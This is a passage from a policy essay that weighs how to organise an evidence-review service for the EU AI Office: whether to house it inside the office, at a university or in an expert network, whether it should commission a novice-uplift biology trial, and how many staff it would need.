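A unit inside the AI Office would have the easiest start. Its staff would know which legal step the official had in mind, and they could read a developer's unpublished trial as soon as the office obtained it. But this request needs a biologist and a trial statistician, and the next one might need a specialist in hacking. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, points out that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. The unit's staff might also find it awkward to tell colleagues that the evidence was missing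 for a case they had spent months preparing.

An outside service at a university could easily consult a statistician there, and companies might accept its briefs more readily. But some officials might think it remote from policymaking, as some in Uganda thought Makerere's service was. The service would probably take longer to understand the legal question, and the AI Office might hesitate to send it confidential documents.

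A network of on-call specialists could supply a biologist who had watched beginners fail. Von Knebel considers expert panels fairly cheap and quick to set up, but warns that industry can dominate them. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's earlier expert group on AI guidelines were ethicists.

A further problem for a network is that the field is small. SecureBio staff helped to write Zhang and colleagues' study and worked with RAND to reanalyse Hong and colleagues' trial, which a METR researcher co-wrote. SecureBio staff also test models before release. Zhang has worked for OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The analysts should phone these people to check facts, but none of them should be the only reviewer of the brief. A network also has nobody whose main job is to finish the brief by the tenth day.

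For this request, I would choose an outside service with permanent staff, a contact inside the AI Office and a list of reviewers who had agreed in advance to read drafts within a day. The contact could be someone from the service who works at the office for a year or two. Von Knebel cautions that such exchanges can leave a regulator more dependent on outsiders unless it finds a way to retain what it learns from them. I base this combination on one hypothetical request and on interviews about health policy services, because no trial has compared the three designs.

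### Should the service commission the missing trial?

Some people who work on AI governance want an organisation that does more than summarise research. It would ask policymakers what they would regulate if they had the technical means, direct researchers to develop those means and turn the results into policy proposals. The history of nuclear test bans offers some support for this idea. Governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1958 but had no reliable way to detect underground tests. The United States expanded detection research in 1960, and the resulting seismic methods later helped make the 1996 treaty possible.

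Critics reply that governments can already commission research and that political will is scarcer. The 36 years between the start of the American programme and the treaty fit that view. The AI Office has also asked outside organisations to develop evaluations it needs to enforce the AI Act.

The official's question is a good candidate for commissioned research, because a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a large, independent trial of novices. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. The post argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger barrier than money, and proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. This schedule assumes that companies can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem, which they can't do for open-weight models that people have already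 downloaded.

I think the service should specify the missing study, including the users, models, comparison, number of participants and threshold for a material effect. The AI Office or a research funder could then choose the team and pay for the work. If the service commissioned the trial itself, it would later have to appraise it and might judge its own project too leniently. If it also wrote the policy proposal, it would become an issue advocate.

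One possible funder is the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Up to two-thirds of the money would therefore come from two companies whose models such a trial would test, so they should have no say in choosing the team or publishing the results.

### How many staff would the service need?

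The number of days for each part of this request is an assumption, based on two analysts who already know the field:

| Work | Staff days |
|---|---|
| Settling the question and keeping in touch with the official | 2 |
| Searching and screening | 4 |
| Appraising studies and checking calculations | 5 |
| Legal advice | 1 |
| Writing and revising the brief | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Makerere's service received 65 questions in 28 months, or about 28 a year. An AI safety service that received as many would need 448 days a year to answer them at 16 days each. Updating the briefs would add 105 days at the earlier example's rate of 150 days a year for 40 briefs. The total is 553 days, or about 2.8 people if each can spend 200 days a year on this work.

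The staffing estimate depends heavily on how many requests arrive and how hard they are. If an average brief took six days, which is the research time for K4DD's rapid reviews, the service would need 1.4 people. If the AI Office asked twice as many questions as Makerere's users did, the service would need about 5.5 people.

Requests also come in bursts. This one would take most of two analysts' time for two weeks, so a team of three could hardly accept a second urgent request during that time. A service could reasonably start with four analysts and someone to manage requests, reviewers and updates, with a lawyer and a statistician available by the day.

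Commissioning trials would require a much larger organisation. If each trial still took four people a full year and a new one started every six months, two teams would always be working. That would mean eight more people and about $3.8 million a year. However, METR expects later trials to be quicker now that researchers have learned how to run them.
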